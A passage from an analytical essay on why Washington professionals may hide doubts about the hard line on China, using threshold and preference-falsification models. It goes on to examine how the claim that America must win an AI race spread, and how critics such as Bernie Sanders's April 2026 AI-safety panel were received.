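Private discontent can therefore build up without any outward sign. In one of Kuran's hypothetical cases, a fifth of the population completely favours the opposition, but nobody supports it publicly because everyone expects to be alone. If people came to expect that more than 15 percent would support it, the movement would keep growing until everyone had joined, but below that level it would shrink back to nothing.

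Communist governments across Eastern Europe collapsed later in 1989, months after Kuran's article appeared. In *Now out of Never*, his study of those events, he argued that people had given these governments "an aura of invincibility" by hiding their dislike of them.

People with the strongest objections have the most to gain from speaking truthfully, so the theory predicts that they will speak first. Washington's visible dissenters may therefore be more dovish than most of those who keep quiet. This fits the account of one of Cerny and Truex's interviewees, who said there was no radical debate about foreign policy apart from a few "socially marginalized" people at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. Mild sceptics might be reluctant to join such a group.

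In other ways the theory fits Washington less well. Opponents of the governments Kuran studied could face prison or worse, while a dove in Washington mostly risks losing a job. To keep the model simple, Kuran also assumed that people always do best by fully backing one side. Mirroring is a compromise between the two sides, and it allows at least some moderate advice to keep circulating. If most people choose that compromise, hidden disagreement is less likely to become public all at once.

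Kuran also left out the hope of changing the policy itself, reasoning that one person's voice hardly matters. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to join a crowd of thousands, but less so for an adviser briefing six people. The economist Eric Rasmusen's *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996) made a similar objection to the later book in which Kuran extended the theory. Rasmusen pointed out that people in small groups know their words may decide the outcome, and may exaggerate or conceal how extreme they are to influence it, behavior that sounds a lot like mirroring.

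Rasmusen added that people sometimes go along with others because they trust their judgement. A trade specialist who repeats what security specialists say about China's missiles may be deferring to them, with no private doubt to hide. The interviewee who talked about overcompensating seems to have described a mix of deference and fear.

### Who speaks first

If people wait for others to speak, the outcome can depend on very few of them. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He imagined a crowd of 100 people in a square. One would riot alone, one would join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

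Granovetter then changed one member of the crowd, so that the person who would have joined after seeing one rioter now needed to see two. This time only the first person riots, because nobody is willing to be second. He imagined that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds were almost identical. He warned that inferring what individuals want from what a group does is risky.

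In a second invented example, ten professionals doubt the hard line on China. The first will say so even if nobody else has, the second needs one other person to speak first, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. Now suppose the first person has applied for a government job and also needs one other person to speak first. Nobody speaks, although all ten have the same doubts as before and the average number of people they need to hear from first has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An outsider would see no disagreement.

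Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before joining than teachers with tenure would. Job security seems to matter for speaking out on China too, since many signers of the 2019 letter "China is not an enemy" were tenured or retired. If someone with that security falls silent or leaves, others who were speaking out because they were not alone may go quiet too.

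Whether people reach their threshold for voicing doubt also depends on how much doubt they can see in others. A doubt shared over lunch at one think tank doesn't make a sceptic at another more willing to speak if they haven't heard it.

The example makes silence look more fragile, and also more permanent, than it usually is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated Granovetter's model with slight randomness in people's behavior, so that they sometimes acted before reaching their thresholds or held back after passing them. This made the outcomes less sensitive to small differences between groups, and sometimes started a movement when nobody had been willing to go first. In the invented example, two people now need just one other to speak. If either of them speaks frankly by accident, the other follows, and so do the remaining eight.

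Macy and Evtushenko found that chance behaviour mattered more in larger groups. Thousands of people work on foreign policy in Washington, so at least one was likely to speak out first, and some did. Interviewees who disputed the idea of groupthink pointed to open criticism from Jessica Chen Weiss and Ryan Hass, whom one interviewee called bold. Those who stayed quiet after that may have been waiting for more people to speak out, or they may have agreed with the policy. The model can't distinguish between these explanations without data on people's thresholds, which Cerny and Truex did not measure.

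### Misjudging the room

Sceptics who keep quiet or sound tougher than they are may mislead each other as well as their opponents. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, describes an early example from the psychologist Daniel Katz. Most white members of American college fraternities told him they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they wrongly thought most other members did object, and they consistently voted for exclusion.

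A few prominent people can lead a group to misjudge what its own members think. Prison guards tend to think other guards are more hostile to inmates than they are themselves, and inmates likewise overestimate other inmates' hostility to guards. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* links this to the hardliners on each side, who are the most likely to see themselves as spokespersons. The same bias can make a group seem more liberal than it is. At Vassar College, which had a liberal reputation, students overestimated how liberal their peers were because the most liberal people on campus were also the loudest.

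Something similar may have happened in Washington. The people Cerny and Truex interviewed most often mentioned Mike Gallagher and Matthew Pottinger, both well-known hawks. Cerny and Truex thought the two men's views dominated discussion "even in rooms they are not in", though their survey suggested that most professionals disagreed with Gallagher and Pottinger. They suspect that professionals collectively overestimate how hawkish the field is.

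They did not measure this and acknowledge that it would be hard to prove. A direct test would ask professionals for their own views and then ask them to guess everyone else's. In the anonymous group, for example, 28 percent agreed that engagement had failed. If professionals guessed on average that half the field agreed, that would be good evidence of pluralistic ignorance. If they guessed about 30 percent, the suspicion would be wrong, at least on that question.

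The interviews offer mixed evidence on whether professionals misjudge how hawkish their field is. Most interviewees felt they could be themselves at work and assumed their colleagues were being themselves too. This could mean that people in the field speak honestly, or that they misread one another. People who regard their own tough opening remarks as tact may well take a colleague's as conviction. But interviewees could readily place themselves in the range of opinion and describe differences between institutions, which suggests they knew the field fairly well. The one who talked about hawkflation evidently wasn't fooled by it. And since few Republicans answered the survey, the field may be more hawkish than the results suggest, in which case professionals who think so are less mistaken than they appear.

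Doubts about specific threats can disappear too. One interviewee described a campaign to stop American cities from buying metro cars from a Chinese state-owned company, on the grounds that the cars could be used for spying. The interviewee thought China had plenty of better ways to spy, but could only call the idea unlikely, not impossible. Another thought that some people played up the prospect of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get Congress to pay for ships and weapons quickly. This interviewee had heard that it was "inconvenient" to say there would be no war in 2027.

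Political scientists call this threat inflation, which means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports. These interviewees may be wrong about the metro cars or Taiwan, and the more hawkish ones thought the government was still underestimating China. But someone who always opens by agreeing that China is dangerous may find it awkward to add that one of the most widely discussed dangers is probably exaggerated.

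### The case for mirroring

Good advisers start with what worries their listeners. A doctor who wants a nervous patient to avoid unnecessary surgery will talk about the patient's fears first, and few people would call that dishonest. The interviewees who described mirroring mostly said things they believed, which is plausible because most professionals in the survey had an unfavourable view of China. One interviewee said, "I play the game, but the substance of my comments aren't playing the game."

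Mirroring may also give moderate advice more influence than bluntness would. An official who has to defend a decision in Congress can use a paper arguing that a narrower export ban would better protect American security, but may have no use for one that recommends the same ban on the grounds that the threat is overblown. If moderates refused to talk about threats, officials might stop inviting them to meetings, and nobody there would propose the milder option. A critic of the race to build advanced AI could reason the same way, although Cerny and Truex do not report how often anyone does.

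Some moderates don't think that winning support for domestic programmes justifies promoting them as ways to compete with China. McCourt's Competitive Coexisters wanted spending on childcare but disliked hearing it promoted this way. Each new programme presented in these terms makes competition with China look more like the purpose of government.

Cerny and Truex interviewed mostly people who give advice, and many of them consider mirroring necessary. The study did not test whether it persuades officials to choose milder policies. An experiment could partly test this by giving officials the same recommendation with and without an opening passage about the threat.

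Mirroring probably hides disagreement most in public, where other sceptics are looking for signs that they are not alone. In a private meeting, the official hears both the warning and the advice that follows it, and can ask what the adviser really thinks. At a public hearing, a journalist may quote only the warning.

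## How the claim that America must win an AI race gained protection

When members of Congress talk about AI, they often go from warning about China to demanding that America win. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said at a hearing in May 2025 that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said, "We want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes them to show that both parties talk this way. Joe Biden had similarly insisted in his farewell address that January that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

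A claim gains protection when people hesitate to question it for reasons other than the evidence. The claim that America must win an AI race may have gained some of this protection from the hard line on China that both parties had already adopted. Cerny and Truex report no results on AI, so the argument for this link has to rest on the claim's origins, how people used it and how well the facts support it.

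### Four claims in one

People who say that the United States must win an AI race are usually making four claims at once:

- Both countries want the same thing. Often this is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person.
- Whoever gets it first will have a lasting advantage.
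- China is close enough to get it first.
- So it would be dangerous for the United States to slow down, or to agree on limits with Beijing.

Someone can reject any of these claims and still be a hawk. An analyst may think that China's leaders want AI mainly to run factories and watch their own citizens, which is an unflattering view of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who expect no lead to last because spies would wipe it out. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Donald Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He may well be mistaken, but he held this view while working for a president who wanted to dominate AI.

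A hawk could also think China is too far behind to win the race. In November 2025, Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, estimated that about 75 percent of the world's high-end computing power for AI was in the United States or run by American companies, and about 15 percent was Chinese. He was speaking with Chivvis in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025). A hawk who credits American export controls with that gap has a reason to worry less.

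Even people who want America to win the AI race have warned about its risks. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". The same year, Wang, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. They wrote that several powers doing this would amount to "global Russian roulette", in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

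### How the race entered official documents

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan that called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the council wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" and make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Americans had good reason to take that seriously. But the council's other aims included economic growth, care for an ageing population and, more ominously, "maintaining social stability". The council admitted that China lacked high-end chips and had far too few top researchers. Its targets for 2030 covered research, laws and the size of the industry, and none of them defined a point at which one country would have won for good.

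DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) described China's AI plan as part of a wider craze for AI, with advertisements on the Shanghai metro offering English lessons taught by machine. The American defence world saw a contest, and Transformer reports that the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that put it on a par with the space race.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, made winning an explicit goal. Schmidt, its chair, and Robert Work, its vice chair and a former deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They judged China to be America's peer in many areas of AI and called its use of AI at home "a chilling precedent" for anyone who valued liberty.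 In the letter, which does not mention AGI, they asked for $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip making.

The commission did not think winning meant cutting China off. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post its view that America could compete "without ending collaborative AI research". The chapter urging the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it" was titled *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*.

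Biden's officials went further on 7 October 2022, when they restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says the restrictions were meant to limit China's supply of "certain high-end chips used in military applications". According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau also cited China's rapid progress with supercomputers and the use of AI to analyse data.

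Three weeks before the chip rules, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave a speech that set out the reasoning behind them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade, and said that America should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Commerce officials repeated the phrase when they briefed the public on the rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

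Some of the people behind the controls seem to have been thinking about AGI as well as weapons. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo recalls that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a worry that China would reach AGI first. Transformer gives a similar account, and adds that after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the belief spread among policymakers that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate. Both accounts of officials' thinking are second-hand, and the official case for the 2022 rules was about military uses.

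By 2024 AGI appeared in official documents too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, one of Congress's two China commissions, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, treats this as a sign that political leaders had begun to advocate a race that had not yet started.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover. Its introduction says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race. The introduction does not name the opponent, China, which appears later in headings such as "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". One of the three officials who signed the introduction was Marco Rubio, who as a senator had led the opposition to Susan Thornton.

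Trump's officials had a different idea of victory from the one that worried Biden's. They wrote that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits. That makes winning partly a matter of market share. Since 2021, people in Washington have used winning to mean succeeding in a broad technological competition, having a military lead in chips, building the first AGI, and selling AI most widely. A critic who gives good reasons to doubt that China is close to AGI has not answered the argument about sales, so someone who wants to defend "the race" can switch to that argument.

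### One argument, opposite policies

Technology companies were citing competition from China to resist regulation well before anyone in government talked about AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in April 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. A press photographer captured his notes, which included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator proposed splitting up Facebook. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes the notes in its history of the argument.

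Facebook, Google, Amazon and others made the case again in 2021 through a lobby group. Its white paper presented new competition bills as a threat to national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then sent a letter making a similar argument. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that big technology companies funded or were linked to. The officials may still have believed what they wrote, but readers could not have known about these ties from the letter.

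Citing China as a reason not to restrain American companies did not always work. In July 2021 Biden signed an order declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not more tolerance of American ones. Around the same time, Beijing was getting tougher with its own giants Alibaba and Tencent, which made it awkward to argue that only America restrained its companies.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI took the argument further in its 2025 advice to the White House on the Action Plan. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in it, with at least one in every proposal. OpenAI cited competition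 with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules on material used to train AI.

Some of these uses of China contradict each other, since it has served as a warning against rules both for having too few and for having too many. Zuckerberg described Chinese companies as free of rules that would bind American ones. But in a series of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, Rijul Gupta, the head of the AI company DeepMedia, urged senators not to adopt "regulations that China has put in place", arguing that a state-driven approach would harm the public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that both industry witnesses and senators linked light regulation to American values.

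Supporters of stronger safeguards have used the argument too. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* describes a summit where Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI helps businesses govern their use of AI, said that America would struggle to beat China if people did not trust its AI. At the same event, Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety. Singh may well believe what she said, but a supporter of safeguards might also say it after deciding that nobody in the room would listen to doubts about the race itself.

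The argument over selling chips to China shows the problem best. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the summit that selling China advanced chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". Krishnan measured success by market share, which favours selling more. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Nvidia called the controls "misguided". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

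Supporters and opponents of chip controls could each accuse the other side of helping China win. Supporters had evidence from China itself. In a public debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company: "Money has never been the problem for us." His problem was the ban on advanced chips. Opponents could answer that shortages give China a strong reason to build its own industry. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) observed that many national security experts were unhappy when the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling a weaker chip, the H20, to China.

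Axios called the race "an all-purpose card" that can support almost any position, so a listener learns very little from a mention of China about whether a policy is good. The race could still be real, since people in a real contest also disagree about tactics. But when everyone in a dispute claims to be the one who will beat China, nobody in it has a reason to ask whether there is a race.

### What China seems to want

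China plainly wants to lead in AI. It is less clear that its government is trying to beat the United States to AGI.

The main evidence against an AGI race is the AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint of China's AI strategy. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan is meant to spread AI through existing industries, lift the economy and help China cope with an ageing population. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks the Communist Party still asks what the technology can do for its goals five years from now. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed every industry but gave no country a permanent victory. Rendall and colleagues add that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race.

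Public documents are limited evidence of what a secretive government intends. A very large computing project is harder to hide, so the absence of any concerted move to centralize China's computing power is better evidence. Transformer treats such a move as necessary for a state-led attempt at AGI on the American model. But a government could support several companies without pooling their computing power.

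Other evidence suggests that China may be racing. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 says that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, as Transformer notes, but it puts general AI on the state's agenda. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates as "general-purpose" AI, so it may sound less momentous to a Chinese reader than "AGI" does in California. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

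The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down because these companies spend much less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But that comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Zhipu is a start-up, while Alibaba can pay for research out of a very large business. Lower spending also doesn't mean the companies are less ambitious, particularly when they say they can't buy the chips they want.

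Some prominent Chinese scientists think chatbots will never lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, believe a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. They disagree with Silicon Valley about how to build AGI, but Zhu's institute presumably still aims to build it, so their work is poor evidence that nobody in China shares that goal.

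China's 2017 plan called for AI to strengthen national defence and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. China could do great harm with better drones, targeting and cyberattacks without building AGI. American planners are right to prepare for that, but this military rivalry doesn't show that there is a sprint to a decisive technology.

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the strongest sceptical view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that the race for global dominance began as "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He is persuasive about the official documents, but "fiction" is too strong for 2026, when Chinese companies say they are aiming for AGI and the state has said it will explore the subject. The evidence fits a Chinese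 government that wants the benefits of AI and supports companies with larger ambitions, but has not visibly committed to reaching AGI first.

### The case for racing

The best argument for racing holds whatever Beijing wants today. Kahl compares AI to electricity, because it will become part of almost everything else. A country that leads in it may also invent better drugs, missiles and ships. When he spoke, the best Chinese models were probably about six months behind the American ones, and he thought the gap had been one or two years not long before. A government that sees AGI as a distant curiosity can change its mind in a week, but building up chips, data centres and experienced researchers takes longer, so a rival that waits for proof of Beijing's intentions may lose the time it needed.

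A small lead could also grow. AI systems already do a good deal of the programming in AI research, and better systems may speed up the work that produces their successors. If this feedback becomes strong enough, a country six months ahead could end up much further ahead. Sceptics reply that inventions still have to be manufactured and bought, as Rendall and colleagues note. But the possibility is too serious for a defence planner to ignore.

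Kahl also thinks it matters who would hold the advantage. He expects Chinese models to spread censorship and propaganda, and fears that AI exported for "smart cities" will help other governments watch their citizens. He has his Stanford students write advice for a president during a crisis in the South China Sea, then ask an American and a Chinese model how Beijing would respond. He says their answers are very different. He concedes that American AI can also serve dictators, but American companies can at least refuse to build the party line into their models.

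Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used safety as an argument against slowing down. In a June 2024 essay, he proposed that the United States build "a healthy lead" and then use part of it to make AI safe. A country only a week ahead of its rival would not have time to stop and check its systems. If the United States slowed down alone, whoever was least careful might end up deciding how much risk to take.

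Rendall and colleagues reply that many things would have to go right for this plan to work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It would then have to accept an American safety regime, or the United States would have to disarm it without intolerable losses. Washington would also have to want to use its lead time for safety work, and they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing so. The Action Plan does, however, recommend research on understanding and controlling AI. They also worry that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

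Kahl made a more modest case than Aschenbrenner. He saw several races and didn't expect a moment when one country had won. America led in models and computing power, but China had installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, against some 35,000 in the United States. He wanted to avoid one race altogether, the race to the bottom on safety. He thought it very hard to slow the competition down and wanted the country to prepare for the shock to jobs while it competed. This is a good argument for investing in AI, protecting secrets and restricting some chips. It gives much less support to the claim that a safety test in California would let China win.

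### Why the claim is hard to rebut

A sceptic can argue that China is probably not racing for AGI, but can't prove that no secret programme exists. The interviewee who doubted the warnings about Chinese metro cars had the same difficulty. If Chinese leaders don't mention superintelligence, that doesn't settle the question either, because they may be uninterested in it or hiding their interest.

The penalties for error may be unequal as well. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China is racing. If the analyst plays down the danger and turns out to be wrong, the damage to their reputation is 20. If they sound the alarm and turn out to be wrong, it is 1. The expected costs are:

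- playing it down: 0.10 × 20 = 2
- sounding the alarm: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9

The analyst does better to warn of the danger, even while believing there is a 90 percent chance that it isn't real. With these penalties, playing down the danger becomes the safer choice only when its probability falls below 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. If the penalties for the two mistakes were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent.

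The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured these penalties in AI policy. The penalties are plausible because people in the wider China debate described tough positions as the safest for a career. False alarms are also hard to expose. If America spends heavily and China never overtakes it, supporters can say the spending worked. If China starts racing in response to America, the warning will seem to have been right all along.

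Hawks fairly answer that governments guard against unlikely disasters, and that losing control of the world's most powerful technology to a dictatorship would be one. Schmidt and Work quoted Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, so anyone who insists on proof of China's intentions may get it too late to act.

But racing makes sense as insurance only if it doesn't do too much harm itself, and it could do a lot. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would leave less time to make AI safe, make cooperation on safety harder and tempt nuclear powers to automate decisions about launching weapons. They also rely on precaution. When the political scientist James Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of, they replied that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable,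 as viruses were before modern medicine. A hawk could make the same argument about a secret Chinese project.

Precaution therefore can't decide the question by itself, because either choice could lead to catastrophe. Kissinger's remark could justify an early agreement to slow down as easily as an early start. Someone has to estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much a policy would change the odds. In Washington, an official who underestimated China would have faced an accusation that had been used for decades, while no accusation was as readily available against one who underestimated the danger of racing.

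### Lobbying and sincere belief

The claim that America must win an AI race could have spread even if no one had been afraid to dispute it, because many of its promoters had money at stake and many of them believed it.

The commercial motive for the claim is well documented. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale one worth $249 million. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that bought mostly into energy, chips and data centres. A political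 fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and fight policies that would give China an advantage in AI.

Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. Their account is not independent of Transformer's, because both draw on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote a paper on the subject with the Transformer article's author. The contracts and advertisements are on record, but the judgement that they shaped policy comes from a small circle of researchers.

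Money wasn't the only motive. Jason Matheny, one of the people Wired linked to the 2022 chip controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, supported two of the research institutes that influenced Biden's policy, as well as a programme that placed AI specialists in Congress and government. (Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) These people had little to gain from selling chips or software to the Pentagon. They seem to have concluded that AGI might come soon and that a dictatorship should not get it first.

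Biden's senior officials also appear to have believed that America had to win an AI race. Axios reported in January 2025 that, whatever they said in public, every private conversation with them about AI came back to China, and that they had calculated each move to stop it from getting ahead. They sounded more hawkish in private, where they should have sounded milder if they had been exaggerating out of fear.

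In June 2026 officials were still asserting the belief in public as forcefully as before. In *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, Quaggin (2026) reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead. Nothing suggests that either man privately doubted what he said.

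Lobbying and belief explain most of the claim's spread, but they don't quite explain why companies with opposite interests all invoked China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Lobbyists did this because it worked, and it worked because legislators already agreed that China was the main rival. Some who heard the argument were convinced, some found it useful, and others may have had doubts they thought it unwise to raise.

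## How challengers of the AI race were received

Some people publicly disputed the claim that America must win an AI race, and several of them were fiercely attacked. An attack is a penalty only if the target loses something, such as a job, a client or an invitation to testify. A senator can shrug off insults that would worry a junior analyst hoping for government work. An attack may also silence people who see it but aren't its target. The record for 2026 contains many attacks but few documented losses, and little evidence of who kept quiet.

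### The Sanders panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held a discussion at the Capitol on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, joined him in person. Two Chinese academics joined online from Beijing: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The event ran for about 75 minutes and was broadcast live, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* in Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine.

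Sanders compared AI to "a runaway train with no brakes" and said the Senate had not seriously discussed the threat. He asked whether scientists who gave AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity were exaggerating. Tegmark thought the danger was much higher than 20 percent if companies continued without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50 percent if nobody acted. Zeng said nobody had a proven way to keep superintelligence safe, though he was more hopeful than Krueger that it might be kind.

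Much of the later discussion was about the race. The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* records Krueger saying that when he told people AI was moving too fast, the two most common replies were now "what about China?" and that nothing could stop it. He answered the question about China by saying that Washington had never gone to Beijing and proposed stopping, so nobody knew what China would say. Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as sandwich shops do, and said it made no sense to let chatbots harm children because of China. He pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had negotiated over nuclear weapons without trusting each other.

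Xue wanted to get rid of "the inaccurate narrative that U.S. and China are engaged in an AI race". He described a worldwide contest to build the best safe and reliable model, accepted that the two governments were rivals, and asked for "safe zones" where their scientists could work together on safety standards. His evidence was thin, because he argued that a disruptive invention could change which companies lead, and that is also true of most races. None of the four panellists thought America should race, so the event presented the case for cooperation without really testing it.

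The attacks began before the discussion started. Fox News wrote that Sanders was "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" and noted that Xue chaired a government-backed expert committee on AI and that Zeng also had ties to it. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox that he respected Sanders's worries about AI, though he found them overstated, but objected to discussing them in partnership with a foreign adversary. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus and said Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table".

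It was fair to ask about the guests, because two academics who advise the Chinese government can't easily criticize it on a livestream from the US Capitol, and Beijing would gain if America slowed down while China carried on. But Sanders read out their positions when he introduced them, and listening to foreign advisers does not give them a say in American law.

Other critics thought Sanders was being foolish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to Sanders asking foreigners how America should regulate AI. Responsible Statecraft reports that Bessent saw more danger in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". *The Washington Post* ran an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". On Fox, Senator Dave McCormick called the approach "crazy", given China's history of espionage and intellectual property theft.

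A few people questioned Bernie Sanders's loyalty. Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called him "America Last Senator Sanders" and said he had a history of embracing communism. The liberal blog Crooks and Liars (2026), which quotes the remarks, reports that Crawford considered Sanders a "threat to national security". The conservative commentator Steve Guest wrote that "communist Bernie Sanders" was looking to the Chinese Communist Party for leadership on AI. Stoll's Daily Wire article, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, said he was working with people close to the party. Two weeks later Grogan (2026), a former adviser to Donald Trump, wrote that critics should go beyond Sanders's "performative outrage" and start "rooting out the other drivers of the anti-AI voices".

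Part of the hostility came from a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced in March to ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed wider rules. Sanders's office said it was meant to "slow down the development of AI". Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the moratorium "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. That was a legitimate kind of objection, because it concerned the bill's likely effect. Crawford's remarks about communism and a trip to the Soviet Union gave no reason to think the bill would work badly.

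Sanders dismissed the criticism, telling reporters that "if President Trump can sit down with President Xi", scientists from the two countries could too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Within days *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were considering official talks about AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Sanders welcomed the plan on 11 May in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September he was preparing a briefing for senators of both parties on AI's "extraordinary dangers". He introduced a bill to ban superintelligence the same month.

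Sanders doesn't seem to have been penalized for any of this. He went on holding events and introducing bills, and he appears to have gained an audience. But he is a poor guide to what would happen to anyone else, because Vermont's voters have re-elected him for decades and he isn't seeking a job at the Pentagon. A congressional aide who attended the panel and agreed with all of it might still hesitate to say so to a future employer.

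### Which doubts drew fire

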